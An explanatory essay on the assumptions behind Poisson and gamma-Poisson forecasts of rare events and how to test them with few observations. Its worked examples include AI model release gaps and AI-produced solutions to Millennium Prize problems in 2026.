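Anthropic released eight Opus models between May 2025 and September 22, 2026. Two of the seven gaps between releases are known only as an average. The other five have a mean of 78 days and a standard deviation of 19 days, about a quarter of the mean. In a Poisson process, the standard deviation of the gaps equals their mean, and five gaps would be this even only about once in 200 tries. This regularity is what one would expect from a development cycle, though five gaps from one product line are weak evidence about laboratories in general.

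To see how a cycle produces regularity, suppose that each release requires four stages of work, one after another, and that each stage takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 17.5 days. Releases then come 70 days apart on average. Right after a release, the hazard is zero because all four stages remain. The chance of another release within 35 days is 14%, compared with 39% for a Poisson process with the same average gap. After 70 days without a release, the chance of one in the next 35 days rises to 65%, but stays at 39% for the Poisson process.

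The yearly counts vary less as well. Over a long period, the variance of the count is roughly its mean multiplied by the square of a ratio, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average length. With four equal stages that ratio is one half, so the variance is a quarter of the Poisson variance. A gamma-Poisson forecast would give too wide a range for the year. It would also overstate the chance of a new model next week if the last one came out yesterday, and understate it if the next one is overdue.

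Laboratories can avoid this pattern by developing several models in parallel. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 21 days after Fable 5.1, so its releases as a whole are less regular than its Opus releases alone.

### When does pooling many laboratories help?

The separate release cycles might average out in a count of the whole industry's releases, because events from many small independent sources are roughly Poisson when combined. The Palm–Khintchine theorem gives a precise form of this result for sources whose gaps between events are independent draws from a distribution that need not be exponential.

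The low hazard after a release shows why. With one laboratory, a release can reduce the hazard to zero. With four equally productive laboratories, a release by one temporarily removes at most a quarter of the combined hazard. With a hundred, it removes at most 1%, so knowing the date of the last release barely helps predict the date of the next.

But the approximation works only over periods that are short compared with each laboratory's release cycle. If a hundred laboratories each released a model exactly every 100 days, starting from unrelated dates, the number of releases on a randomly chosen day would be very nearly Poisson, with a mean of 1. The number in any 100 days, however, would always be exactly 100, whereas a Poisson count with that mean has a standard deviation of 10. The theorem therefore does not justify a Poisson forecast of the yearly total for laboratories that each release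 several models a year, no matter how many laboratories there are.

The theorem also doesn't apply when laboratories' release times are linked. Laboratories may wait for the same new chip, aim for the same conference or respond to one another's launches, and even a weak link of this kind matters more as the number of laboratories grows. If each of 100 laboratories has the same chance of a release next week, and every pair has a correlation of 0.01, the variance of their combined count is about twice what it would be if they were independent. With four laboratories, the same correlation raises the variance by only 3%.

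### Is a launch of three models one event or three?

Some clusters exist only because of how events are counted. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra by itself and then Sol and Luna together. Nolan reports that Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 first and planned to release two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, over the following weeks. Each company has three events if we count models and one if we count generations. If we count launch days, OpenAI has two and Anthropic has two or three, depending on whether Sonnet and Haiku arrive together. A company can therefore turn a cluster into a steady series by spacing out its launches, even if it builds the same models.

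Counting solved ciphers raises the same problem. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) describes a well-known list of 50 unsolved ciphers in which a whole set of German radio messages is a single entry. Many Enigma messages sent on the same day shared a key, so someone who recovers that key can read all of them. That could count as one solution or as one per message.

The choice of what to count as an event affects the forecast's range as well as its mean. If launches follow a Poisson process averaging four a year, and each launch contains three models, the yearly number of models has a mean of 12 and a variance of 36. The chance of a year without any new model is e^(−4), or 1.8%. If the models were instead independent Poisson events averaging 12 a year, that chance would be e^(−12), or about 0.0006%. The gamma-Poisson forecast also wrongly treats 12 models as 12 separate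 pieces of evidence about the rate, when there were only four launches.

A forecaster who wants to know whether any new model will appear next month should count launches. To estimate how many models a testing team will have to examine, the forecaster should predict the number of launches and, separately, the number of models in each.

### Contagion or a varying rate?

Counts alone are not enough to explain clustering that survives a sensible counting rule. In *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, Greenwood and Yule (1920) studied accidents among 647 women making explosive shells over five weeks. The women averaged 0.47 accidents each, for which a Poisson distribution predicts about 406 women with no accidents, but there were 447. A negative binomial distribution predicts roughly 443. This distribution arises if each woman had a constant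 accident rate and the rates varied between women according to a gamma distribution.

Contagion can produce the same distribution of counts as constant rates that differ between laboratories. In one year, half of a group of laboratories might release no models, a quarter one, an eighth two, and so on. One possible explanation is that each laboratory has its own constant rate, and the rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 a year. Another is that all the laboratories start the year with a rate of 0.69 a year, and each release raises that laboratory's rate by another 0.69, for example by bringing in money for the next model. Both explanations predict exactly these proportions, but they lead to different forecasts. A laboratory that released three models would average two releases next year under constant rates and four under contagion.

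Feller (1943), in *On a General Class of "Contagious" Distributions*, warned that a good fit to the negative binomial is not evidence of contagion. Launches in batches can also produce this distribution, if the batches arrive as a Poisson process and their sizes follow a suitable distribution.

Exact dates sometimes help distinguish contagion from constant rates. In the laboratory example, half of the releases would fall in the first six months under constant rates, compared with 41% under contagion. But a rate that rises for every laboratory could also produce the 41%. Short-lived contagion, as in a Hawkes process, produces a more distinctive pattern, with events bunched just after each earlier one, though a brief common cause can produce the same pattern. Some contagion, such as that in the Pólya urn, can't be detected from the dates at all.

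Chance deviations from the expected count are more informative. In the invented record of 1, 2, 4 and 8 events, the rate may double every year for outside reasons, or each event may lead to an average of two events the following year. The expected count for the fifth year is 16 either way. If only 10 events occur that year by chance, the expected count for the sixth year is still 32 under the outside trend, but 20 under contagion. One such year proves little, because the sixth-year count will also vary by chance, but a long record of deviations could distinguish the two explanations.

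An event that something unrelated delays or prevents is even better evidence. If a power failure delays one company's launch by two weeks and its rivals' launches slip as well, the rivals were probably responding to that company. Internal calendars could show whether a company moved its launch date after hearing about a competitor's. For the ciphers, the solvers' logs and messages could show who had seen an earlier solution before starting work and who had only gained access to the same new model.

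## How large are the errors when the assumptions fail?

The size of the error depends on how badly an assumption fails and on what question the forecaster is answering. For the invented record of 1, 2, 4 and 8 events, the gamma-Poisson forecast for the fifth year has a mean of 4 and a 95% interval from 0 to 9. If the doubling continues, the expected number is 16, and a Poisson count with that mean would land above the interval 96% of the time. Under the forecast, the probability of 16 or more events is only about 1 in 11,000.

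The error is small if the only question is whether any event will happen in year five. The forecast chance is 97%, and the true chance is almost 100%.

### When the rate rises

Suppose that the rate grows exponentially, so that s years into the record it is λ₀e^(gs), where g is the growth rate. Over a record of T years, the expected number of events is the integral of this, λ₀(e^(gT) − 1)/g, and dividing by T gives the average rate. The rate at the end of the record is λ₀e^(gT). Dividing the second by the first gives

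current rate / average rate = gT / (1 − e^(−gT))

For a rate that doubles every year, g is ln 2, or 0.693. After four years gT is 2.77 and the ratio is 2.77/(1 − 1/16) = 2.96. A forecast based on the average rate is therefore too low by a factor of about three at the start of year five.

The rate also keeps rising during the forecast period. Over the next t years it averages (e^(gt) − 1)/(gt) times its starting value, which is 1.44 for one year of doubling. Multiplying 2.96 by 1.44 gives 4.27, the ratio of the next year's 16 events to the record's average of 3.75. The virtual event raises the forecast from 3.75 to 4, so the actual shortfall is a factor of 4. The shortfall grows with the length of the forecast. Over three years, continued doubling would bring 16 + 32 + 64 = 112 events, while the forecast is 12.

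The table gives the current rate as a multiple of the average rate, for records of different lengths.

| Change in the rate | 2-year record | 4-year record | 10-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 1.85 | 2.96 | 6.94 |
| Rises 30% a year | 1.29 | 1.61 | 2.83 |
| Rises 10% a year | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.55 |
| Halves every year | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.007 |

For slow growth, the ratio of the current rate to the average rate is close to 1 + gT/2, because the average rate is roughly the rate at the midpoint of the record, T/2 years ago. Growth of 10% a year over four years therefore causes only a small error, with the current rate about 20% above the average.

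When the rate is rising, a longer record makes the forecast more out of date. In the invented record, where the number of events doubles each year, the total after n years is 2^n − 1. The forecast for the next year is then 2^n/n, while the number due is 2^n, so the forecast is too low by a factor of exactly n. That factor is four after four years and ten after ten, even though the forecaster has updated on every event.

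The posterior does not show this error. After four years it has a mean of 4 events a year and a 95% interval from 2.3 to 6.2. If the rate has grown smoothly and produced the expected 15 events, the current rate is about 11 a year. Further data will narrow the interval, but not around the current rate.

For rarer events, an error in the rate can substantially change the estimated chance of at least one event. If three events occurred in the past ten years, the time-invariant Laplace rule gives a 1 − (10/11)^4 = 32% chance of at least one more next year. But if the rate has been growing by 30% a year, and three was the expected total for those ten years, the chance is 62%. A forecaster would probably act differently on 32% than on 62%, whereas the difference between 97% and 100% would matter little.

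### When the rate falls

For the reversed record of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the forecast for year five is also 4. If the halving continues, the expected number is 0.5, so the forecast is eight times too high, compared with four times too low for the rising record. The busy early years, which least resemble the present, dominate the average.

The forecast error for the falling record is smaller in absolute terms, at 3.5 events instead of 12. But the forecast gives a 2.8% chance of a year with no events, when the true chance is 61%. A company that hired staff to handle the expected events would more likely than not have no events that year.

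A forecast that counts every event on record also takes many quiet years to come down after a boom. If five years pass without an event, the forecast is still 16/9, or about 1.8 events a year, although the expected number for the tenth year is below 0.02.

### When events come in bursts

Consider a record of 12 events in 6 years. The rule gives a (6/7)^13 = 13% chance of a year with no events, and so an 87% chance of at least one. Now suppose that the events came in three bursts of four, each with a single cause. The forecaster really has three pieces of evidence, the exponent drops from 13 to 4, and the chance of at least one event falls to 46%. In general, if S events came in bursts of k, the chance of none in the next t years is

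(1 + t/T)^−(S/k + 1)

The main error here is in the spread of the forecast. Counting single events gives a mean of 2.2 events for next year, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Counting bursts gives a standard deviation of 3.5 and a slightly higher mean of 2.7, because the virtual event becomes a virtual burst of four events. The chance of eight or more events is 0.4% on the first count and 15% on the second. A forecaster who treats the events as independent is therefore too confident that at least one will happen, and far too confident that there won't be many.

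The posterior for the long-run rate is too narrow as well. Its 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 3.5 events a year if each event is counted as an observation, and from 0.7 to 5.8 if each burst is. The width of a gamma posterior relative to its mean shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so treating each burst of k events as k observations makes the posterior too narrow by a factor of about √k.

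Such a nominal 95% interval can miss the true rate more than a third of the time. Suppose that bursts of four events arrive independently, once every two years on average, so the true rate is 2 events a year. Many forecasters each watch a separate six-year record and calculate a 95% interval by counting each event separately. The interval contains the true rate only if the forecaster sees two, three or four bursts, which happens in 62% of cases.

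A rising rate raises the chance of at least one event and bursts lower it, so the two errors can partly cancel. If the bursts in the example now arrive at twice their average rate over the record, the chance of at least one event next year is 68%, and the original 87% is less far off. The forecast's spread is too narrow in both cases, so the errors in spread don't cancel.

### When events are too regular

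A laboratory that releases a model every six months averages two a year. A Poisson model with that rate gives a 1 − e^(−2/12) = 15% chance of a new release in the month after the last one, when the true chance is close to zero. Five months later, when the next release is due, the Poisson model still gives 15%, but the true chance is close to 100%.

These errors cancel out for anyone who doesn't know the date of the last release. One month in six contains a release, so the correct probability for a randomly chosen month is 17%, and the forecast of 15% is nearly right. Over several years the forecaster would look well calibrated, since releases would happen in about as many months as the forecasts implied. But the forecasts wouldn't show which months were more likely to have a release.

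A strict six-month schedule produces exactly two releases in a full year, but the Poisson model gives that outcome only a 27% chance. It gives a 14% chance of no release and a 32% chance of three or more. This is the least dangerous of the failures considered here, since the forecaster prepares for surprises that don't happen.

### A real case: the Millennium Prize Problems

In May 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven mathematical problems. Grigori Perelman solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, in papers from 2002 and 2003. Nobody had solved another by the end of 2025, which makes one event in 25.6 years. The period starts with the announcement of the prizes, so the exponent in Sevilla and Erdil's rule is S + 1, or 2, and the chance of no solution in 2026 is (1 + 1/25.6)^−2 = 92.6%. The rule gives a 7.4% chance of at least one solution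 and a 0.4% chance, or about 1 in 240, of two or more.

Two solutions to Millennium Prize problems were announced in 2026. On September 8, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the agents found that the equations can break down in a "singularity", and that the proof passed the proof-checking software Lean. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library checked all 17 million lines within a day and declared full confidence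 in the proof.

The first solution barely changed the forecast of the second. Under the rule, the chance of a solution in the rest of the year was 2.3% just before September 8. Counting Navier–Stokes raised the chance of another by December 31 to 3.5%. A mathematician would surely have revised the forecast by more after hearing that 10,000 AI agents had needed only 88 hours, but the rule uses only the fact that an event occurred.

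### How many problems fell in 2026?

The count of two depends on what qualifies as a solution. The nearest candidate for a third is the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the theory behind the nuclear forces. A solution must show that the quantum version of the theory exists in a mathematically rigorous sense, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. In late October OpenAI announced a proof of the first part, existence. *Yang-Mills Exists*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), describes this as only the first step towards the prize.

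A committee of physicists then examined the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Poisson counts are whole numbers, so the proof can't be counted as half a problem. If it were counted as a whole problem, the total would be three, and the rule's probability for three or more was about 1 in 4,800.

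OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the Yang–Mills result on October 26, also announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is that any algorithm for a certain standard logic puzzle needs time that grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Its failure doesn't settle the related question of P versus NP, another Millennium problem, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still much too slow to show that P equals NP.

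Rumours circulated about two more problems. On September 11, 凤凰网's *突发！OpenAI又拿下一个千禧年难题* (2026) repeated a social media claim that OpenAI had nearly finished verifying a solution to the Hodge conjecture, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to settle the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of December 4 mentions neither conjecture and discusses progress only on Riemann and Navier–Stokes, so the best count for now is two.

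A forecaster who counted prizes awarded in 2026, rather than solutions, would get zero. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the institute's rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal followed by two years of review, so no solution announced in 2026 could win a prize that year. The institute had made one award before then, in 2010, to Perelman, who declined it. With one award in 25.6 years, the forecasting rule gives a prize in 2026 the same 7.4% probability as a solution, although anyone who had read the prize rules could have been nearly certain that no prize would be awarded.

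The total changes again if we count proofs instead of problems. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that on the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even with no outside force acting on the fluid. November 20 therefore brought two new proofs, which shared an author, but only one newly solved problem.

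### Which assumption failed?

The assumption of a constant rate is the most likely source of the error. People solved one of these problems in 25 years, and then AI systems that had not existed for most of that time solved two in 73 days. Events before 2026 provide very little evidence about how fast such systems solve problems.

A gamma-Poisson forecast adapts very slowly to a jump like this. The average rate over the whole record gets halfway from the old level to the new one only when the record contains as much time after the jump as before it. If the rate jumped at the start of 2026, the forecast would get halfway in 2051. At a high rate, the four remaining problems would run out long before then.

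Two solutions are too few to test independence, that is, to show whether one made the other more likely once AI had raised the rate. But for a forecaster at the end of 2025, AI was a possible common cause of solutions to all six remaining problems, as it later was for the ciphers. Suppose, for illustration, that the forecaster had seen a 20% chance that AI with a 30% chance of solving each problem would arrive in 2026, and had otherwise trusted the rule. The chance of at least one solution would have been 24% instead of 7.4%, about three times as high. The error would have been larger for two or more solutions, with a chance of 12% instead of 0.4%, almost thirty times as high.

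There may have been some contagion too. 4gravitons argues that AI has made prestigious problems more tempting, because people no longer need to spend a career becoming the right kind of expert before they try one. Daily Baltic reports that Alpöge worked on the Riemann proof for roughly six weeks, so the work would have begun in early October, about a month after the Navier–Stokes announcement. TechSpot reports that OpenAI released hundreds of proofs in October, including a major advance towards the Riemann hypothesis. Either the announcement or the release could have encouraged Alpöge, but Alpöge had already reported in the summer that an Anthropic model had found a counterexample to another old conjecture, so the work might have happened anyway.

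The list of problems is also finite. We can account for this by assuming that each unsolved problem has the same constant hazard and counting problem-years instead of years. Seven problems were open for about three years and six for about the next 22, which makes about 157 problem-years with one solution. The chance of at least one solution in 2026 is then 7.2% instead of 7.4%. The finite list therefore cannot explain why the rule was so far off, and accounting for it makes the events of 2026 slightly more surprising.

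The difference between the calendar and problem-year versions of the rule matters more from now on. If no other problem is solved before the end of December, the calendar version will give a 14% chance of at least one solution in 2027. The problem-year version will give 9%, because only four problems remain. Both figures are probably too low, because they still average over the long period before AI could do this kind of work. It is hard to say by how much, since the remaining problems may be the ones that AI finds hardest.

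### How much of this is hindsight?

The Millennium problems are a striking example, chosen because the forecast failed. Forecasters could apply the same rule to hundreds of other lists of famous unsolved problems or long-awaited inventions. Even if every assumption of the model held, and each of 100 unrelated lists had a 0.4% chance of a surprise this large, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least one such surprise. The 1 in 240 figure therefore makes the evidence against the model look stronger than it is.

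The better evidence against a constant rate is that other lists also had surprises that autumn, namely the cluster of solved ciphers and OpenAI's October release of proofs. Ordinary luck at a constant rate would not produce surprises on several lists at once, all involving the same new tools.

Hindsight also makes the change look easier to foresee than it was. TechSpot reports that Tao, commenting on the October advance, predicted that humans and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050. The proof arrived within two months. The comparison is loose because Tao gave a date by which it might happen, not a best guess, but it suggests that even someone who knew about the new tools would have struggled to estimate how high the rate had become.

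The starting date matters too. A forecaster who applied the rule at the beginning of 2004, after one solution in 3.6 years, would have put the chance of no further solution by the end of 2025 at (3.6/25.6)^2, or 2%, yet none came. This error was in the opposite direction, and it fits the complaint in *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* that such rules tend to make rare events too likely. It can be explained without a changing rate. If the forecaster had left out the virtual event, the chance of 22 years without a solution would have been 14%, which is not especially surprising.

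## How can a forecaster test the assumptions with few events?

A forecaster can test the assumptions behind a gamma-Poisson forecast without knowing the rate. If events arrive independently at a constant rate and n of them fell within a window of T years, each was equally likely to fall at any moment in the window, whatever the rate. The forecaster can therefore compare the real dates with n dates scattered at random. This comparison gives a p-value, the chance of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one if the assumptions hold. By convention, a record fails the test if its p-value is below 5%. A short record can easily pass even when the assumptions are false, so the forecaster also needs to know the test's power, the chance that it detects a violation of a given size.

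### Is the rate rising or falling?

The Laplace trend test compares the mean event date with the middle of the window. A random date in a window of T years has a mean of T/2 and a variance of T²/12, so the average of n such dates has a standard deviation of T/√(12n). The test statistic is

z = (mean event date − T/2) / (T/√(12n))

If the rate is constant, z is approximately normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A value above 1.64 is evidence of a rising rate at the 5% level.

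The invented record has only yearly counts, so we place each event in the middle of its year. In the first three years there are 7 events, which happen on average 1.93 years into the record, compared with a midpoint of 1.5 years. This gives a z of 1.31 and a p-value of 9.5%, so the test does not detect the yearly doubling. After four years there are 15 events, with an average of 2.77 years compared with a midpoint of 2. The z is then 2.57 and the p-value 0.5%, so the test detects the increase.

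The miss after three years is unsurprising, because with seven exact dates the test has only about a 43% chance of detecting a rate that doubles every year. With fifteen events over four years, the chance is about 91%. Bain, Engelhardt and Wright simulated 5,000 records for each of several other kinds of growth in *Tests for an Increasing Trend in the Intensity of a Poisson Process* (1983). When the rate rose in a straight line from zero, the Laplace test detected the increase 59% of the time with 10 expected events, 86% with 20 and 99% with 40. When the rate kept rising but at a slowing pace, the figures were 32%, 44% and 64%.

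*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes the Laplace test as optimal when the rate changes exponentially. If the rate grows as a power of time, the Military Handbook test is optimal. It adds up 2 ln(T/t) over the event dates t and compares the sum with a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. An unusually small sum indicates a rising rate. Bain and colleagues recommend this test when the form of the growth is unknown, because it was at least 90% as powerful as the best of their six tests in every case. For the invented record, it gives p-values of 10% after three years and 0.6% after four, almost the same as the Laplace test.

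The Laplace test can miss a boom followed by a bust. Counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1 put the mean date in the middle of the window, so z is zero. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect more patterns. It finds the largest difference between the share of events that have occurred by each date and the share of the window that has passed. *Earthquake Declustering Using Supervised Machine Learning* (2025) uses this test to check whether earthquakes look Poisson after aftershocks are removed.

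This generality reduces the test's power. If we space the invented events evenly within each year, the largest difference comes early in year three, when 53% of the window has passed but only 20% of the events have occurred. That difference of 0.33 is just below the 0.34 needed to fail the test with 15 events, although the Laplace test showed a clear trend in the same record.

### Do the counts vary too much?

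To check for overdispersion, divide the window into k equal periods, count the events in each, and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. A Poisson process gives a ratio of about 1. Clustered events push it higher and regular events push it lower. The p-value comes from comparing

(k − 1) × variance / mean

with a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

After three years, the invented counts of 1, 2 and 4 have a mean and variance of 2.33, so their ratio is 1, as expected for a Poisson process, even though the rate is doubling every year. After four years the ratio is 2.6, the statistic is 7.67 with 3 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 5.3%. The excess variance comes entirely from the trend, but the test cannot show that because it ignores the order of the counts and would give the same result for 4, 1, 8 and 2.

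Forecasters should therefore check for a trend before they check for clustering. Someone who ran only the variance test might conclude that events come in bursts, and widen the forecast's range without raising the expected number of events.

A forecaster who has found a trend needs to allow for it when checking for clustering. For each year, the forecaster squares the difference between the observed count and the count expected from the trend, then divides by the expected count. The sum of these results again has approximately a chi-square distribution, but with one fewer degree of freedom for each parameter of the trend, such as its starting rate and its growth. A trend that doubles from 1 fits the invented counts exactly, so the sum is zero and no sign of clustering remains.

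Real records are harder to judge because the forecaster has to estimate the trend from the same events being tested. A curve flexible enough to follow every burst will make any record look Poisson. Nelson and Leemis (2020) knew of only one proposed test for whether a single record comes from a Poisson process with a changing rate, which others later refined. The test assumes that the rate stays constant within short stretches.

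The variance test can also reject the Poisson distribution for a standard textbook example of it, deaths from horse kicks in the Prussian army. Mijburgh and Visagie (2020), in *An Overview of Goodness-of-Fit Tests for the Poisson Distribution*, tested the army's yearly totals from 1875 to 1894. The variance of the totals (19.3) is 1.97 times their mean (9.8), and the p-value is about 1%. The danger may have varied from year to year.

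In their simulations with 50 periods and a true ratio of 1.5, the test detected the excess 54% to 57% of the time, depending on the distribution. A forecaster with four yearly counts has a much smaller chance of detecting it. Cutting the years into months would give more periods but no more events, and it would split any burst longer than a month across several periods. The test is also nearly useless against other distributions with equal mean and variance. When every count from 0 to 4 was equally likely, which makes both equal to 2, it rejected the Poisson distribution only 1% of the time.

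### Do the gaps look exponential?

A Q–Q plot is a simple way to check whether the gaps between events follow an exponential distribution, with many short gaps and a few long ones. The forecaster sorts the n gaps from shortest to longest and plots the i-th one against −m × ln(1 − (i − ½)/n), where m is the mean gap. If the gaps are exponential, the points lie close to the diagonal. Bursts produce more very short and very long gaps than an exponential distribution would, while a regular schedule produces fewer.

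The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test quantifies this comparison as the largest difference between the observed share of gaps up to each length and the share that the exponential distribution predicts. The five known gaps between Anthropic's Opus models are 60, 70, 73, 75 and 111 days. None is shorter than 60 days, but an exponential distribution with the same mean, 78 days, predicts that 54% of gaps will be shorter than that. This is the largest difference, so the test statistic is 0.54.

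The Opus gaps fail this test, with a p-value of about 0.5%, because the difference exceeds the correct threshold for five gaps, about 0.44. The usual table gives a threshold of 0.56, which the difference doesn't reach, but that table assumes that the forecaster knew the mean in advance. *The Distribution of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Cramer–von Mises, and Anderson–Darling Test Statistics* (Evans, Drew and Leemis, 2008) explains that the statistic has a different distribution when the mean is estimated from the same data. Fitting the mean brings the curve closer to the observations, so a smaller difference is significant.

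Even two gaps between events can fail a test of whether they come from the same exponential distribution. Evans and colleagues consider the values 95 and 100. If the assumption holds, the shorter gap's share of the total is equally likely to be anything from zero to one half, so the chance of a share of at least 95/195 is 1 in 39, or 2.6%. The Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to the extremes of the distribution, gives 6.7% for the same two values. At a 5% threshold, they fail the first test but pass the second.

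### Are successive gaps related?

Gaps can have an exponential distribution and still depend on one another. Short gaps might follow short gaps, for example. To check, calculate the correlation between each gap g and the next:

r = Σ (gᵢ − mean)(gᵢ₊₁ − mean) / Σ (gᵢ − mean)²

If the N gaps are independent, r falls between −2/√N and 2/√N about 95% of the time. With 14 gaps the limits are ±0.53, so the check can detect only strong dependence.

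A trend can also produce this correlation. With the 15 invented events evenly spaced within each year, r is 0.58, because the long gaps come at the start of the record and the short ones at the end. A forecaster who has not checked for a trend might mistake the trend for contagion.

### Simulating fresh records

Formulas based on the normal and chi-square distributions can be inaccurate for small samples, so a forecaster can use simulation instead, which works for any statistic. Mijburgh and Visagie estimate the Poisson mean from the data, draw new counts from a Poisson distribution with that mean, and recalculate the statistic. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of simulated records with a statistic at least as extreme as the one from the real data. If the statistic involves an estimated quantity, such as the mean gap, the forecaster must estimate it again for every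 simulated record.

Another method keeps the total number of events fixed and scatters them at random over the window, so we don't need to estimate the rate. For a short record, we can count every possible arrangement. Seven events can fall into three years in 3⁷ = 2,187 ways, and 274 of those have a mean date at least as late as the invented record's. The exact p-value is therefore 12.5%, compared with 9.5% from the normal approximation. For fifteen events in four years, the exact p-values are 0.5% for the trend and 5.3% for the variance, the same as the approximations gave.

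### Scoring past forecasts

A forecaster can also pick an earlier date, make a forecast using only the events known by then, and compare it with what happened next. The time-invariant Laplace rule gives these results for the invented record.

| Year forecast | Earlier record | Forecast mean | Actual events | Forecast chance of that many or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 event in 1 year | 2.0 | 2 | 50% |
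| 3 | 3 events in 2 years | 2.0 | 4 | 17% |
| 4 | 7 events in 3 years | 2.7 | 8 | 1.7% |

These errors matter more to a forecaster than a p-value does, because they show how far wrong the forecasts were and in which direction. A forecaster can also compare methods by multiplying the probabilities each method gave to the counts that occurred, or equivalently by adding their logarithms. Here the product is 8.4 times as high for a forecast based only on the latest year's count as for one based on the whole record.

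The rival method must be one the forecaster could have chosen in advance. A rule that next year's expected count is double this year's would score 47 times as high as the whole-record forecast, but anyone can invent that rule after seeing counts of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Three held-out years are also very few, and the last of them, with 8 events, accounts for most of the difference.

The held-out periods should be the same length as the periods the forecaster cares about. Scores for year-long periods would not show that a forecast gives the wrong chance of a release next week.

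### Zynga's game launches

In *When games meet reality*, Forró, Cauwels and Sornette (2012) checked all three Poisson properties on product releases by the games company Zynga. They wanted to value the company, which had a market value of about $7 billion when it went public in December 2011. Its games gained players quickly and then slowly lost them, so its future audience depended on how often it launched new ones. They examined the launch dates of all of Zynga's more than 60 games, and of the top 20 separately.

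The study checked for a constant rate by plotting the cumulative number of launches against time and comparing it with a straight line. It used correlations between gaps to check independence, and a Q–Q plot to check whether the gaps followed an exponential distribution. For the full set of games, launches stayed close to or below the line, the correlations fell within their limits, and the gaps looked roughly exponential. For the top 20, the last few launches came faster than the fitted rate, and the shortest gaps departed from the exponential pattern. Forró and colleagues attributed both discrepancies to "insufficient statistics" and used a Poisson process to simulate 20 years of launches. Their central estimate of Zynga's value was $3.4 billion.

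The evidence for a Poisson process was weak, especially for the top 20 games. Twenty games have only 19 gaps, so a correlation of 0.4 would have fallen within the limits. The study also judged the rate by eye instead of using a trend test. But the main concern was that launches might be speeding up, in which case a constant rate would undervalue the company, and the full set of games showed no sign of that. A slowdown would have strengthened the study's conclusion that Zynga was overpriced.

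The faster launches among the top 20 games may have come from how the study chose them. Those games had more than 98% of Zynga's recent users. Because games lose players with age, a new game was more likely to make the list than an equally successful old one, so launches on the list would appear to speed up even if the actual launch rate were constant. Lists of "notable" AI models can have the same bias if people judge old models by how much they matter today.

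### What does a passed test show?

The more likely a test is to detect a violation of the Poisson assumptions, the more informative a pass is. *Power of earthquake cluster detection tests* (Dimer de Oliveira, 2012) measured this likelihood, called the test's power, for records as short as those of the world's largest earthquakes. Seismologists had argued over whether the giant earthquakes of 2004 to 2011 formed a cluster, and several tests had found that chance could explain them. Dimer de Oliveira simulated 10,000 clustered records, each covering 110 years with an average of three clusters per century. Each cluster lasted 15 years and produced events at a rate of four per decade, and no events occurred outside the clusters.

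These records averaged about 13 events. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the gaps rejected the Poisson model for about 40% of them, and a chi-square test on the counts rejected it for about 20%. A test on the time spanned by several successive events did better, rejecting the model for 70% to 80%, but it used a long-run rate that no real forecaster would know.

A pass should change a forecaster's mind only a little. Suppose the forecaster initially thinks that a Poisson process and this kind of clustering are equally likely. A Poisson record passes the gap test 95% of the time and a clustered one 60% of the time, so by Bayes' theorem a pass raises the probability of a Poisson process from 50% to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60) = 61%. A pass on the chi-square test raises it to 54%. A failure is far more informative. Because 40% of clustered records fail the gap test and only 5% of Poisson records do,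 a failure raises the probability of clustering from 50% to 89%.

A forecaster who already has good reasons to expect a trend or clusters should therefore still expect them after a dozen events pass a test of the Poisson assumptions.

### False alarms

A record can also fail a test because of how someone assembled it, commonly because the window starts or ends at a striking event. Suppose a forecaster runs the Laplace test on the day of the seventh event and includes that event. Because its date is the latest possible, it adds 0.65 to the expected value of z and raises the chance of falsely finding a rising rate from 5% to about 14%. Starting the window at an event biases the test toward finding a falling rate. A forecaster can avoid both biases by leaving out any event that defines the window. For example, the two Millennium Prize solutions of 2026 came 73 days apart. Counting both gives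 a rate of ten a year, but leaving them out gives a count of zero, because both define the window and no solution fell between them.

A forecaster can make the same mistake by noticing a busy period and then testing it. If 15 events fall at random over four years, the chance that the fourth year contains at least eight is 1.7%, but the chance that at least one of the four years does is 6.9%. The 1.7% figure applies only if the forecaster picked the fourth year before seeing the data.

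Duplicate or linked entries cause false alarms too. *On the Correct Use of Statistical Tests* (2010) discusses an earlier analysis of 118,415 earthquakes, in which a chi-square test found that they were not spread evenly over the days of the week. The day of the week has no plausible effect on earthquakes, but a large earthquake sets off many aftershocks, often on the same day, and the test treated them all as independent.

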